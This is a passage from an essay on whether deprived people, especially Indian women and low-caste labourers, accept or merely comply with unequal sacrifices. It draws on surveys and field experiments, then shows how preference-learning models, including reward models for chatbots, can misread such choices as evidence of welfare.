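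Some of the answers may also not have been the widows' own. Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap (2017), in *Morbidity in India since 1944*, note that in Indian health surveys one member of a household may answer for another. If a son said that his widowed mother was well, his answer doesn't show whether she had lowered her expectations. Singur was also a single area just after a famine, which may have killed the frailest widows before anyone could interview them.

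*Widowhood status, morbidity, and mortality in India* (Hossain and James, 2023) provides a partial check, using data on 82,607 married or widowed people aged 25 and over. Interviewers recorded in 2004–05 whether each person had tuberculosis, high blood pressure, cardiovascular disease, diabetes or asthma. The table gives the percentage in each group who had died by the next round of the survey, in 2011–12.

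| Group | No condition reported | At least one reported |
|---|---|---|
| Married men | 7.7 | 24.1 |
| Widowers | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Married women | 3.3 | 9.8 |
| Widows | 22.3 | 28.0 |

Widowers died more often than widows, so some of the complaints in Singur may have been accurate. But the difference in deaths is far smaller than the difference between 45.6 and 2.5 per cent in Singur. These percentages are also not adjusted for age, and widowed people are mostly older than married people.

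Reports of illness predicted death about as well for widows as for wives. The death rate was 5.7 percentage points higher among widows who reported a condition than among widows who didn't, and the same gap among married women was 6.5 points. Hossain and James then separated younger from older people and adjusted for caste, wealth and education, and still found no evidence that widowhood changed the link for women. If widows overlooked or concealed their illnesses much more than wives did, we would expect a weaker link among widows. So present-day widows don't seem especially likely to leave illness unreported, at least for these five conditions.

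Caste affects how deprived Indian widows are. Jensen compared women's body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) using a national survey of women in their late forties. In higher-caste landowning households, widows averaged 21.7 and other women 22.9. In landowning households of the scheduled castes, a historically disadvantaged group, widows averaged 20.7 and other women 20.4. Higher castes often restrict widows more, and custom commonly discourages widows from taking paid work or eating foods such as meat and eggs. Widowhood seems to harm some better-off women more than poorer ones because the restrictions on them are stricter.

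Jensen acknowledges he can't tell whether the widows ate less by choice or because their families gave them less. The average BMIs he reports are also all above 18.5, the usual threshold for being underweight. A widow who says she is well therefore isn't necessarily mistaken, and without measurements from Singur, nobody can tell how many of its women were mistaken.

### Kerala and Bihar

Sen (2002) made a similar argument about whole populations in *Health*, a short *BMJ* editorial. Kerala had the highest literacy of any Indian state and the longest life expectancy, about 74 years. It also had by far the highest rate of reported illness, even among people of the same age. Bihar, where people died younger and had very poor schools and medical services, was among the states with the lowest rates. Americans reported even more illness than people in Kerala, disease by disease. Judged by these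 reports alone, Bihar would be the healthiest of the three and the United States the least healthy.

Sen argues that people with access to schooling and doctors learn to recognise their illnesses, while people without it think treatable symptoms are normal. He makes an exception for pain, because someone who feels no pain is not in pain, even if a doctor thinks otherwise.

Unlike the fox, a man in Bihar who thinks a constant cough is normal may still want to be healthy as much as anyone else does. He lacks information, and a health worker could correct his report without changing what he wants. The comparison between states is therefore better evidence about what people notice than about what they have stopped hoping for.

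People in Kerala may also have more illness to report. A diabetic who gets treatment can live for decades and be counted in many surveys, while an untreated one may die before the next survey. Comparing people of the same age doesn't remove this problem.

The pattern appears in more than one survey. Srinivasan and colleagues found that in national surveys going back to the 1950s, people in Kerala, West Bengal and Punjab reported more illness than the national average, and people in Bihar, Rajasthan and Uttar Pradesh reported much less. In *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, Chen and Mahal (2010) used both self-ratings and more objective indicators of disability and ill health, and found that region generally has a significant effect on how older women perceive their health. This fits Sen's view that people in different places judge by different standards.

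Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009), in *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?*, tested Sen's view on individuals. They reasoned that if disadvantaged people fail to notice illness, the least educated should report no more of it than the most educated, and perhaps less. In three national surveys from 1995 to 2004, the least educated reported more. According to Srinivasan and colleagues, the odds that people with no schooling reported any illness were about 1.5 times those of the better educated, and the odds that they reported being sick in the previous 15 days were about 2.5 times those of people educated beyond secondary school. Subramanian and colleagues concluded that self-reports deserve more trust than Sen gave them. Using a 2014 survey, Srinivasan and colleagues also found that people of lower social and economic status reported more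 illness.

This is good evidence that poor Indians don't generally describe themselves as healthier than rich ones, but it doesn't show that they report all their illness. Suppose 40 of every 100 people without schooling are ill and half of them say so, while 15 of every 100 graduates are ill and all of them say so. The survey would record 20 cases among the unschooled and 15 among the graduates. It would correctly show that the unschooled are sicker, but the gap would appear to be 5 cases per 100 instead of 25.

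Sen and his critics can therefore both be right. People in the same state share doctors and ideas about what is normal, so differences in their reports may follow differences in their health fairly closely. Comparisons between states also pick up differences in medical care and awareness. But even within a state, reports may not always follow health closely. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a 2002 study of Kerala by Dilip, in which people in the highest spending group were 41 per cent more likely to report illness than those in the lowest. Larocque, Mohindra and colleagues (2007), in *Is the "good" self-reported health of Paniya tribes (Wayanad, Kerala, India) misleading?*, raise the same doubt about the Paniya, who are among the lowest social groups in the state yet report comparatively good health.

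### Self-reports and medical tests

*The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) compares the illnesses people reported with the results of medical tests on the same people. The data come from a 2010 survey of people aged 45 to 85 in four states. Survey staff took three blood pressure readings from each person and tested for lung disease with a spirometer, which measures how much air someone can breathe out and how fast. The self-reports missed most of the disease that these tests detected. Using self-reports instead of test results to estimate the effect of either high blood pressure or lung disease on earnings would give a figure more than 80 per cent too small.

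The interviewers asked whether a health professional had ever told the person that they had the condition. Someone who has never seen a doctor can truthfully answer no. High blood pressure also often has no symptoms, so even someone with very high expectations for their health may not notice it. The gap therefore largely reflects poor access to medical care, as Onur and Velamuri emphasise.

Similar gaps exist in rich countries. In an English study of high blood pressure that they cite, the corresponding error was 68 per cent. In a Canadian study of 13 kinds of disease, more than half of the people with each disease on their medical records didn't report it. Deprivation seems to widen the gap, since the error in India was larger and the English study found that richer people were less likely to miss the condition. But deprivation can't be the whole cause, because the problem is so common in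 Canada.

General questions about health get more accurate answers than questions about particular diseases. Onur and Velamuri note that people's ratings of their overall health reliably predict mortality in both rich and poor countries. A woman may correctly report that her health is poor without knowing that she has high blood pressure.

### Whether people get used to poverty

Health reports can be wrong because people lack information, even if their hopes have not fallen. Life satisfaction is a more direct test of whether people come to terms with having little. If they do, their satisfaction should fall when they become poor and then recover over the years. Clark, d'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2016), in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, looked for this pattern in data on almost 54,000 people living in Germany between 1985 and 2012. Satisfaction was lower among people in poverty,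 and lower still in deeper poverty. They found little sign of recovery while poverty lasted, writing that "poverty starts bad and stays bad". No particular cause of becoming poor explained the lack of adaptation.

The result counts against the idea that poverty automatically reduces what people want, and it counts more against Elster's version of adaptation than Sen's. The Germans who became poor during the study knew what they had lost and could see neighbours who still had it, as the fox could see the grapes, but most of them apparently didn't decide that it wasn't worth having. The women near Mahabubnagar had never had clean water and knew no other way to live. A study that follows people from the moment they become poor can't detect low expectations that date from childhood. Germany is also a rich country, and few Germans regard poverty as the proper condition of a wife or a caste.

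Poor people do not generally come to think that they are doing well. Many have illnesses they don't know about, mostly because they rarely see a doctor. Lowered expectations are most plausible where a person has been at a disadvantage since childhood and everyone around her treats this as normal, but the evidence for this consists mainly of life histories and one old survey. We have good reason to believe a woman in that position when she complains, because habit and upbringing both discourage complaint, but we still need to check her weight and blood pressure if she says she is well.

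## Whether people accept the sacrifice or only comply with it

A woman who never complains about a small share may have stopped wanting more, or she may want more and see no safe way to get it. Sen emphasised the first possibility. In a later version of his argument (1990), he wrote that great inequalities often survive because the people who lose from them come to think them legitimate, so that the underdog becomes "an implicit accomplice". Agarwal (1997), in *"Bargaining" and Gender Relations*, replies that "compliance need not imply complicity". She thinks women mostly see their interests well enough but lack the means to act on them openly.

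Sen also mentioned hopelessness and resignation, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis. Agarwal objects that he treats these as ways of coming to accept the established order, even though a woman without hope may know that her family is treating her unfairly.

### Hidden savings and silent claims

Obedience looks much the same whatever the reason for it, so Agarwal collected reports of what women do when their husbands and in-laws aren't watching.

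In Bangladeshi villages, one woman stored rice in another woman's house to hide it from her husband, and another had a neighbour raise a goat for her. Women hid their savings in the roof, in hollow bamboo or under piles of cloth. Sri Lankan women who worked with coconut fibre hid money in several places, so that after a beating a woman could reveal one hiding place and let her husband think he had everything. Some women pretended to be possessed by a spirit to get food that their families otherwise denied them.

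In north-west Pakistan, wives secretly sold household grain. Their husbands called it theft, but the wives thought they had earned the money through their work. This is the most useful of the examples because it shows that the wives rejected the family's view of who contributes. Hiding the money would, by itself, show only that they wanted it.

Silence can be as misleading as obedience. Nhanu, a woman from the Tamang community in Nepal, had bought a bronze drinking bowl with the profits of her trading trips and left it at her parents' house. After her father died, her brothers divided the family property and put the bowl in one brother's share. She knew at once that the bowl was hers, but she said nothing. She got it back only because another brother spoke up for her. If he had kept quiet, an observer might have recorded that she gave it up willingly.

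Agarwal also questions whether apparent generosity is altruistic. Women in South Asia usually give up their claims to inherited land in favour of their brothers, but they may need those brothers to take them in if they are widowed. Mothers in northern India often invest more in sons than in daughters, and they depend on sons in old age. Agarwal doubts that altruism would favour one sex so clearly. She also notes that among the Khasis of north-east India, who trace descent through the mother, women eat before their husbands if the men are out late. Khasi women depend less on men than women in the north-west do, although Agarwal accepts that a different upbringing may explain part of the contrast.

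The evidence that women hide money comes mostly from fieldworkers' accounts, which don't show how many women do it. The women in Bangladesh usually described what other women had done, perhaps to protect themselves or because they were repeating gossip. And most women spend the money they control on their families. A woman can reject her husband's authority over money and still put her own needs far below her children's. So hidden savings are better evidence that women resent men's control than that they give full weight to their own welfare.

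The appeal to long-term self-interest is also too flexible. We can describe almost any gift as an investment if we look far enough ahead, much as a revealed preference theorist can describe any consistent choice as maximising utility. To test this explanation, we would need to know whether women who no longer depend on their brothers still give up their land.

Agarwal doesn't claim that women reject every unequal rule. A woman may believe that child care is women's work and still object to violence and to men's control of cash. Jayamma, the brick-kiln worker, also objected to some unequal rules and not others. Agarwal uses the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term "doxa" for customs that seem so natural that people never ask whether they are fair. A woman who follows such a custom has neither judged it fair nor secretly resisted it. Agarwal's position is therefore more compatible with Sen's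 than her slogan suggests.

### Bargains and bundles

A woman may also obey an unequal rule because she expects to benefit from it later. The sociologist Deniz Kandiyoti developed this idea in *Bargaining with Patriarchy* (1988). In the kind of household she describes, a bride moves in with her husband's parents and must obey both the men and her mother-in-law. If she has sons, she can expect authority over their wives one day. By middle age she has made most of the sacrifices and is only beginning to benefit. Kandiyoti used this to explain why older women sometimes resist changes that would free younger ones. They may understand their interests well, since a daughter-in-law who can leave no longer has to serve them.

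On this account, a woman who eats last at twenty-five might expect others to serve her at fifty-five. But Calvi's estimates of older Indian women's shares of household resources suggest that many get little in return, at least in consumption.

In *Minds of Their Own* (2002), the philosopher Uma Narayan discusses the women of the Pirzadas, a Muslim community in Delhi, who wear the veil and live in seclusion. The women found the veil uncomfortable and knew that seclusion limited their education and movement, but they also took pride in the veil as a sign of modesty and of their community's standing. Narayan describes them as choosing a bundle of things they want and things they don't, without the power to separate them. She rejects both the idea that such women are prisoners who veil only because others force them to and the idea that they are dupes who endorse the practice completely because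 they grew up with it.

Suppose a woman's welfare rises by 6 units from her relatives' respect and falls by 2 from the discomfort of the veil and by 3 from the schooling she misses, for a total of 1. If giving up the veil would lose her the respect and leave her with 0, she will keep the veil. An observer who concluded that she doesn't mind missing school would be wrong by 3 units. If the community respected her just as much with an education, she would choose both the respect and the schooling.

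### What people say in private

Anthropologists have found a similar mixture of obedience and dissent in the caste system. In the late 1950s, Gerald Berreman lived in a village in the Himalayan foothills of northern India. His first interpreter was a Brahmin. When that man fell ill, Berreman replaced him with a Muslim, and low-caste villagers began to speak much more freely, as he described in *Behind Many Masks* (1962). He found that few of them thought they deserved their low rank, although they often objected to their own place in the hierarchy rather than to hierarchy itself. If he had worked only with the Brahmin, he might have reported much more agreement than there was.

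James Scott, a political scientist, made a broader argument from fieldwork in a Malaysian rice-growing village in *Weapons of the Weak* (1985). Poor villagers were polite to rich landowners in public but mocked them among themselves, and some stole rice or worked slowly. Agarwal takes the term "everyday resistance" from him. In a later book, *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), Scott distinguished two claims that people tend to confuse: that subordinate people believe the social order is just, and that they believe it is inevitable. He thought the second was far more plausible, and it fits Nhanu's behaviour while her brothers divided the property.

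What people say in private can also mislead, because they are still speaking to an audience. A poor man complaining to his friends may exaggerate his anger, just as he exaggerates his respect when speaking to a landlord. And if a researcher treats every sign of contentment as pretence, nothing could count as evidence of acceptance. To tell the two apart, we need situations in which people who accept the sacrifice would act differently from people who only comply with it.

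### What each explanation predicts

The table shows roughly how we should expect a woman who has been taking a small share to respond to each of three changes in her circumstances.

| Why she takes the small share | She gets control of some money | Nobody can see what she chooses | She could manage outside the household |
|---|---|---|---|
| She believes it is right | She hands the money over or spends it as the family would | She chooses as before | She asks for no more |
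| She fears a penalty or has no alternative | She uses the money to do what she wanted to do before | She takes more | She asks for more or leaves |
| She expects support in return later | She keeps giving as long as she needs the support | She gives less, since nobody will repay a gift they can't see | She gives less |
| She wants some parts of a bundle | She pays to avoid the parts she dislikes | She drops the parts that matter only to other people | She leaves only if she can keep what she values |

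These predictions assume that the change is real and that she believes in it. A promise of secrecy has no effect on someone who expects the interviewer to gossip. Having a bank account doesn't give a woman control of money. In focus groups described in *Diagnosing norms and norm change in rural Bangladesh* (2023), women said of household money, "We can keep it but cannot spend it." *Trapped by the Lack of Control Over Savings* (2022), a paper on Pakistan, cites several studies in which many women opened accounts but few used them much. If such a woman goes on as before, we can't conclude that she was content.

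A woman who earns money for some years may also stop believing that wives belong at home, and she will then behave like someone who never believed it. A quick response is therefore better evidence of earlier reluctance than a slow one. Privacy removes a woman's fear of what others will say, but not the sense of duty she was brought up with.

### Wages in a woman's own account

An experiment in northern Madhya Pradesh, in central India, changed who received women's wages. India's rural employment programme entitles each household to up to 100 days of paid work a year. Officials in the study area usually paid a wife's wages into the account of the male head of the household. In *On Her Own Account*, Field, Pande and colleagues (2020) studied 5,851 couples in which the wife had no bank account of her own. The couples lived in 197 clusters of villages, in four districts that the researchers chose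 for their severe gender inequality.

The researchers assigned the clusters at random. In some, they only helped women open accounts. In others, they also arranged for the programme to pay women's wages directly into the new accounts, and in some they offered a short training session on how to use the accounts. Another group of clusters received none of these. The main comparison is between women who received an account, direct payment and training and women who received only an account. Both groups were offered an account, but they differed in how much control they had over their pay.

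Women with direct payment and training worked more, scoring a modest 0.11 standard deviations higher on an index of paid work. Among women who had never worked for the programme before, the difference was 0.21, and 0.28 for private-sector work. About three years after the experiment began, the difference among these women was still 0.19, and it came entirely from private jobs.

The most informative result is that women took more private jobs, even though private employers almost always paid in cash and the experiment didn't change what they paid. If the women had stayed at home because they thought a wife should, a new way of paying government wages would have given them no obvious reason to look for other work. Simple bargaining theory predicts that they would work less, because a woman with a larger share of the household's money can afford to.

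Field and colleagues suggest that many women had stayed at home because they deferred to husbands who feared disapproval. In the control villages, 70 per cent of women said that their husband had the main say over whether they worked. On average, men expected 56 per cent of the community to think a man a bad provider if his wife had a job. When a wife gains power, the household gives more weight to her wish to work and less to his embarrassment. The lasting increase was in private work. This counts against the simpler explanation that husbands had been taking part of their wives' earnings and direct payment made this harder, because that would mainly encourage work for the programme.

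The women's own opinions also support Agarwal. In an average control cluster, 23 per cent of women agreed that women cannot go out to work, compared with 34 per cent of men. Women who had never worked for the programme were no more conservative on such questions than women who had, but the husbands of those who had never worked for it expected significantly more disapproval from the community. So the women who responded most to the change had not believed more strongly than the others that they belonged at home. This comparison should be treated with some caution, because the researchers had not planned it when they registered the study.

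The results also give Sen some support. After three years, women with direct payment and training had become 0.10 standard deviations more favourable to women's work. Men's own opinions hardly changed, but both sexes expected less disapproval from others. Some women had apparently partly accepted the rule and came to accept it less, as we would expect from Sen's account of outside earnings. The researchers measured these attitudes only in the later survey, so they can't show whether women changed their minds first or went to work first. *On Her Own Account* (2021), the published article, still concludes that norms had initially kept women out of private jobs.

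None of this shows how much better off the women were. A woman who takes a job on a building site and still cooks every meal may have more say at home but less sleep. The women who had never worked for the programme did become more independent in their purchases and movements, which is some evidence of a gain. But the experiment measured whether women worked, not what they ate or how tired they were.

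Results from other programmes suggest that the payment arrangements mattered. *Effects of Interventions to Improve Access to Financial Services* (2025) cites a review of 25 microcredit studies, which found at best small and statistically insignificant effects on women's control over household resources. The paper lists private payments and payments into a woman's own account among the methods that may work better. If a husband can take over his wife's loan, the results don't show whether she would have wanted to use it herself.

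### Paying to control money

In *Measuring and Changing Control*, Almås, Armand and colleagues (2016) measured how much money women from poor households in urban areas of what is now North Macedonia would give up to receive a payment themselves instead of their husbands. Each woman sat in a room with a female assistant and chose on a computer between a sum for herself and another, usually larger, for her husband. The researchers later paid out one of her choices at random. The husband's sum was between 400 and 800 denars (about 7 to 14 US dollars), which was 42 to 84 per cent of what an average household in the sample spent in a day.

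The procedure found the amount at which a woman no longer cared whether she or her husband got the money. Suppose the husband would receive 600 denars and the woman chose 550 for herself. The next offer to her was 138. If she then chose the 600 for him, the next offer was 344, halfway between the last two. The offers continued this way until they were no more than 20 denars apart. A woman who was indifferent between 420 for herself and 600 for her husband was willing to pay 180 denars for control.

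If a household acted as one person, a wife would take the larger sum regardless of which spouse received it. Her willingness to give up some money to receive the rest herself suggests that she expects her husband to spend it differently from how she would. This counts against the view that she sees no difference between her own interests and her family's, although she may want the money for her children rather than for herself.

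An earlier government programme made it possible to see what happens when women's position improves. For about three years it had offered these households money if their children attended secondary school. It paid the mother in randomly selected municipalities and the household head, usually a man, in the others. In the experiment, women from the municipalities where mothers were paid were willing to pay less for control. A woman who already has some say over the family's money has less reason to buy more. The published version, *Measuring and Changing Control* (Armand, Almas and colleagues, 2018), also concludes that offering the money to mothers strengthened women's position.

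A wife's unwillingness to pay is therefore hard to interpret. A powerful wife won't pay because she can influence how her husband spends the money. A wife who believes men should handle money won't pay either, nor will one who expects her husband to take it as soon as she gets home. The average result fits weak bargaining power better than acceptance, but it can't be used to identify which reason applies to a particular woman.

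Ordinary survey questions don't settle whether people accept the sacrifice or only comply with it. Almås and colleagues point out that when researchers ask who makes household decisions, many people answer that both spouses do. These answers hardly changed after a large Mexican programme began paying women, although other studies found that the programme had substantially changed women's position in the family.

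Experiments with married couples in Pakistan separated the wish to choose from the wish to get a better result. In *Intrahousehold Consumption Allocation and Demand for Agency*, Afzal, D'Adda and colleagues (2022) let people pay to decide what they would consume instead of leaving the decision to their partner. People often had a practical reason to pay. According to a draft of the article (Afzal, d'Adda and colleagues, 2021), many were no better at guessing their spouse's preferences than a stranger's, and many ignored preferences they knew about. A well-meaning husband may therefore still give his wife the wrong things.

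But some people paid even when they knew their partner had already given them what they would have picked, so they gained only the right to decide. Women were willing to pay although they had little power to make decisions at home. In another version of the study, Afzal and colleagues call this a sign of "pent-up demand for agency", and they report that women's demand fell after a programme designed to empower them. As in North Macedonia, women seem to have paid less for control once they had more of it.

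This is evidence against treating wives' silence as acceptance, but it is weaker than the evidence from the wage experiment. *Gender and Agency within the Household*, an earlier paper on Pakistani couples by the same researchers, found no evidence of pent-up demand for agency among women. It also found that women had less influence over more important household decisions. A woman who pays to make her own choice in a laboratory might still not dare to choose at home, while one who doesn't pay might be content or might see little point in a freedom that ends when she leaves the room.

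### Refusing the work of another caste

The strongest evidence that some people really accept a costly rule comes from rural Odisha, in eastern India. In *Does Identity Affect Labor Supply?*, Oh (2021) offered one-day jobs to 630 male casual labourers from seven castes, six of them scheduled castes. Every job paid the same wage for five hours of work, mostly making paper bags. The jobs differed in an extra task that the worker did in private. Some of these tasks, such as washing clothes or mending leather shoes, are traditionally linked to a particular caste. Others, such as washing farm tools, were similar but had no such link.

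Men were about as likely to accept a task associated with their own caste as a similar task with no caste link. Compared with the similar task, acceptance was 23 percentage points lower when the task was associated with a higher caste than their own, and a further 28 points lower when it was associated with a lower one. These men had found only about two days of paid work in the previous week, so turning down work was expensive.

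Oh then hired another 106 men to make paper bags and offered them extra money to switch to other tasks for part of the day. The largest bonus was 3,000 rupees, ten times the daily wage and nearly a month's earnings in the season when farm work is scarce. Yet 43 per cent refused to spend ten minutes on a task linked to another caste. Since 15 per cent also refused similar tasks with no caste link, the difference of 28 percentage points is a better estimate of the effect of caste.

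Most men either accepted for 30 rupees or less or refused at any price. Only about a fifth were in between, so an average would describe very few of them. The rule was close to absolute for some men and barely mattered to others, even though they belonged to the same caste and had much the same need for money.

Oh also varied whether the men decided in private. In some villages they expected others to learn of their decisions, and in others the researchers promised to keep them secret, but this made no measurable difference. In the published article, Oh (2023) stresses that men gave up large payments even when they decided in private. Among those who refused caste-linked tasks in the main experiment, half gave only personal reasons, such as feeling ashamed, a quarter mentioned both personal reasons and other people's reactions, and 7 per cent mentioned only other people's reactions.

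This is hard to explain as obedience under threat. The men still had to tell the interviewers what they had chosen, and some may have doubted the promise of secrecy. But Oh notes that another study of labourers in Odisha used a similar method and found that secrecy made men more willing to work below the usual wage, so it seems such promises can work there. The men who object most strongly themselves may also be the ones who worry most about their neighbours' reactions. If so, they would already refuse in private, and making the choice public would not lead more men to refuse.

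These men differ, though, from the woman who eats what is left in the pot, because the rule she follows puts her below other people. A man who refuses to do the work of a lower caste loses income, but he also protects his position above that caste. He may believe in the hierarchy as it applies to the castes below him but resent being ranked below others, as Berreman's low-caste villagers often did. The additional 28 points for lower-caste tasks are therefore weak evidence of whether people accept their own subordination.

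The 23-point gap for higher-caste tasks is more relevant, since a man who turns down such work isn't protecting himself from a lower rank. He may think that each caste, including his own, should keep to its own work. But this estimate is less certain than the one for lower-caste tasks. In separate surveys, Oh found that people were more likely to have done tasks linked to their own caste, so unfamiliarity might account for part of the gap. She found no sign that experience explained the extra reluctance to do lower-caste work.

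## How a preference learner turns a sacrifice into a welfare estimate

Oh was able to vary the labourers' tasks, pay and privacy and ask the men for their reasons, but a preference learner often has only a record of what people chose. The standard model uses that record to give each option a number, which people can easily mistake for a measure of how good the option is for the person who chose it.

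### From choices to scores

People don't always choose what they like best, so the model allows for some randomness. It assumes that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(βU), where U is the option's utility and β measures how consistently the person picks options with higher utility. If β is zero, she chooses at random, and if it is very large, she almost always picks the option with the highest utility. Machine-learning researchers call this Boltzmann rationality, after a similar formula in physics.

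With two options, x and y, and β set to 1, the formula becomes:

P(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[U(x) − U(y)]))

If the utilities are equal, she chooses each option half the time. If x is better by 1, she chooses it 73 per cent of the time, and if it is better by 3, she chooses it 95 per cent of the time. A learner works backwards from these frequencies, calculating the difference in utility as the natural logarithm of the odds, ln[P(x)/P(y)]. Setting β to 1 only fixes the unit, because the same choices could come from a woman with strong preferences who chooses carelessly or one with weak preferences who chooses carefully.

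Chatbot developers use the same two-option formula, which statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model. People compare two answers to a prompt, and a program called a reward model learns to score each answer. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) explains that training adjusts the scores to make the observed comparisons as probable as possible. For each comparison, it reduces −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where r is an answer's score and σ is the formula above applied to the difference. Developers then train the chatbot to give answers with high scores.

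Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that raters usually judge whether an answer meets a standard such as helpfulness or harmlessness. A rater who picks the more helpful answer isn't claiming that it makes her or anyone else better off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish the preferences a method happens to collect from preferences about one's own welfare and from preferences about what is best all things considered, including for other people.

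The mistake is to fit scores to one kind of preference and use them as if they measured another. Recommender systems come closer to this than chatbots do. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, many papers on them are based on the assumption that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one she finds most rewarding. An aid agency would make the same mistake if it fitted the model to records of family meals and treated the scores as measures of benefit.

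### Three readings of the same meals

Suppose a woman decides every evening whether to eat her full portion or give part of it to another family member, and she gives food away nine times in ten. The odds of giving are nine to one, so the learner sets the utility of giving higher than the utility of keeping by ln 9, or about 2.2. If its designers treat utility as welfare, they will conclude that giving food away is much better for her.

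But the 2.2 may combine two things. Let w be the difference that giving makes to her own welfare, leaving aside any penalty for refusing. Let r be role pressure, the effect of the duties, expectations and penalties that come with being a wife or daughter-in-law. If she responds to the sum, her choices show only that w + r = 2.2. The table gives three of the many pairs that fit.

| Own welfare (w) | Role pressure (r) | Meaning | How often she would give without the pressure |
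|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0 | Giving benefits her, perhaps because she enjoys seeing her son eat | 90% |
| 0 | 2.2 | Giving makes no difference to her welfare, and she does it because of her role | 50% |
| −2 | 4.2 | Giving harms her, but the pressure outweighs the harm | 12% |

Observing more evenings of the same kind narrows the margin of error around 2.2, from about 2 in either direction after 10 evenings to about 0.2 after 1,000. This makes the estimate of the sum more precise but gives no information about its parts. A designer who sees the narrow margin may wrongly think the welfare estimate has become reliable.

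*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) contains a short proof that applies to this case. Suppose a charity wants to send groceries to the household if giving food away is good for the woman, and to offer her a meal at a clinic if it is bad for her. If both possibilities leave the same record, any method that uses only the record must recommend groceries equally often in both. If it recommends them 70 per cent of the time, it is wrong 70 per cent of the time when giving harms her. No such method can guarantee being wrong less than half the time, which is how often a coin toss would be wrong. The proof doesn't rule out learning what people want, because reliable statements, interventions or well-founded assumptions could distinguish the two possibilities.

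The last column of the table suggests letting her choose where nobody can see her. The three pairs then predict very different behaviour, but only if privacy removes all the pressure. If half of it remains because she still feels the duty, a woman for whom giving is harmful will give 52 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as an indifferent woman who feels no pressure. The observer therefore needs to know how much of the pressure privacy removes. It may be very little, since Oh's labourers refused as often in secret as in public. Weighing the woman or testing her for anaemia would provide evidence about w that doesn't depend on the pressure.

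Even if the first row of the table were correct, it would not show how well she was doing. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on inferring preferences and beliefs from behaviour, explains that only differences in value can be inferred from the odds. Utilities of 2.2 and 0 fit her choices as well as 102.2 and 100, or −97.8 and −100. Her choices could be the same whether she was well fed under both options or starving under both. An agency therefore can't find the worst-off people in a village by comparing their estimated utilities.

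The same paper counts the unknowns in models where a choice also affects a person's later circumstances. With two possible situations, such as hungry and well fed, and two actions in each, choices provide two independent numbers. Even after some simplifying assumptions about the rewards, the model has eleven unknowns. Eight describe how actions change the situation, and a researcher with enough data can observe those directly. The other three are two rewards and a number for patience, and two numbers are too few to determine all three. A mother who enjoys feeding her son and a patient mother who expects him to support her in old age could therefore make identical choices.

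### Options she never had

The learner also has to assume what else she could have done. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, illustrated the problem with a man who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one he notices. A robot that assumes he also considered the cheaper, larger packet will infer that he likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

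For the woman, the error can reverse the ranking of the two plates. Suppose a full plate eaten in peace has a utility of 3 for her, a small plate 1, and a full plate followed by a beating −3. She can choose only between the last two, which differ by 4, so she takes the small plate 98 per cent of the time. A learner that records plates but not beatings will assign the small plate a utility 4 higher than the full one, even though the small plate is worse for her by 2 when she can eat the full one in peace.

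Freedman and colleagues sorted such errors by how the learner's list of options differs from the person's and by whether the best option was available to the person. The woman's case belongs to their worst category because the best option is on the learner's list but not on hers, and she has an option that the learner left out.

The categories were tested with simulated people who moved across a grid towards a goal and preferred short routes with little lava. Regret was the loss from acting on the robot's mistaken estimate instead of the estimate it would have made with the right list of the person's options. Average regret was 2.06 in the worst category and 0.23 when the robot's list contained all of the person's options plus better ones that the person lacked. It was about zero when the robot's list and the person's actual options overlapped only partly but both included the best option.

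The median was zero in every category, so a few very bad trials produced the high average. In one of them, the person had only bad routes and took the least bad. It happened to be the longest route on the robot's list and the one with the most lava, so the robot inferred that she wanted long routes and lava. Each category had 24 trials with mostly random lists, so the figures can't be used to estimate how often the error occurs in households.

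Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers might do well to assume a longer list of options. This would help if the list only lacked an option, such as the full plate with a beating. But the full plate in peace would still be on the list, and the learner would still treat it as an option the woman had considered and rejected. Someone has to know what happens in that house to take it off. Freedman and colleagues also suggest that a robot could check its list with the person, though a woman may not want to mention the beatings while her in-laws are listening. A choice that wasn't on the list would at least reveal the mistake, but the small plate she chooses is already on it.

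### Choices that don't aim at welfare

So far the woman has been aiming at something, whether her own welfare or the demands of her role, and usually achieving it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what a learner could infer without assuming this. They divided behaviour into a reward function, which scores actions by what the person really wants, and a planner, which turns the scores into actions and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. They proved that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

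At least three explanations therefore fit the woman's meals perfectly:

- Giving has a high score, and she picks the action with the highest score.
- Giving has a low score, and she picks the action with the lowest score.
- All actions score zero, and she gives food away whatever the scores are.

When several explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing both the scores and the planner leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged and adds very little to the program, so an explanation and its opposite are about equally simple. The three explanations above are also close to the simplest possible, because a program can construct each of them directly from the behaviour. A realistic account of a person's wants and biases would probably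 need a longer program, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it.

A wrong choice can lead to a large loss. A result by Everitt and colleagues implies that if a system knows nothing about the reward function, then whatever it does, its loss under some reward function would be at least half of the greatest possible loss.

The woman could be giving regardless of the scores, though nobody seriously believes that she is trying to do as badly as she can. A wife who has always followed the rule that wives eat last may keep following it whether or not it suits her. Watching her in more situations wouldn't necessarily settle the matter, because a planner could produce any behaviour in those too. Even the private meal is informative only if we assume that she would act for her own benefit once the pressure was gone.

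Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people value or what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that it can't get these from observation alone. One such assumption is that hunger is bad for people, which Sen relies on when he counts being well nourished as part of welfare. Others are more open to dispute. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. A designer who thinks adults normally look after themselves will interpret the woman's meals differently from one who thinks wives normally do their duty.

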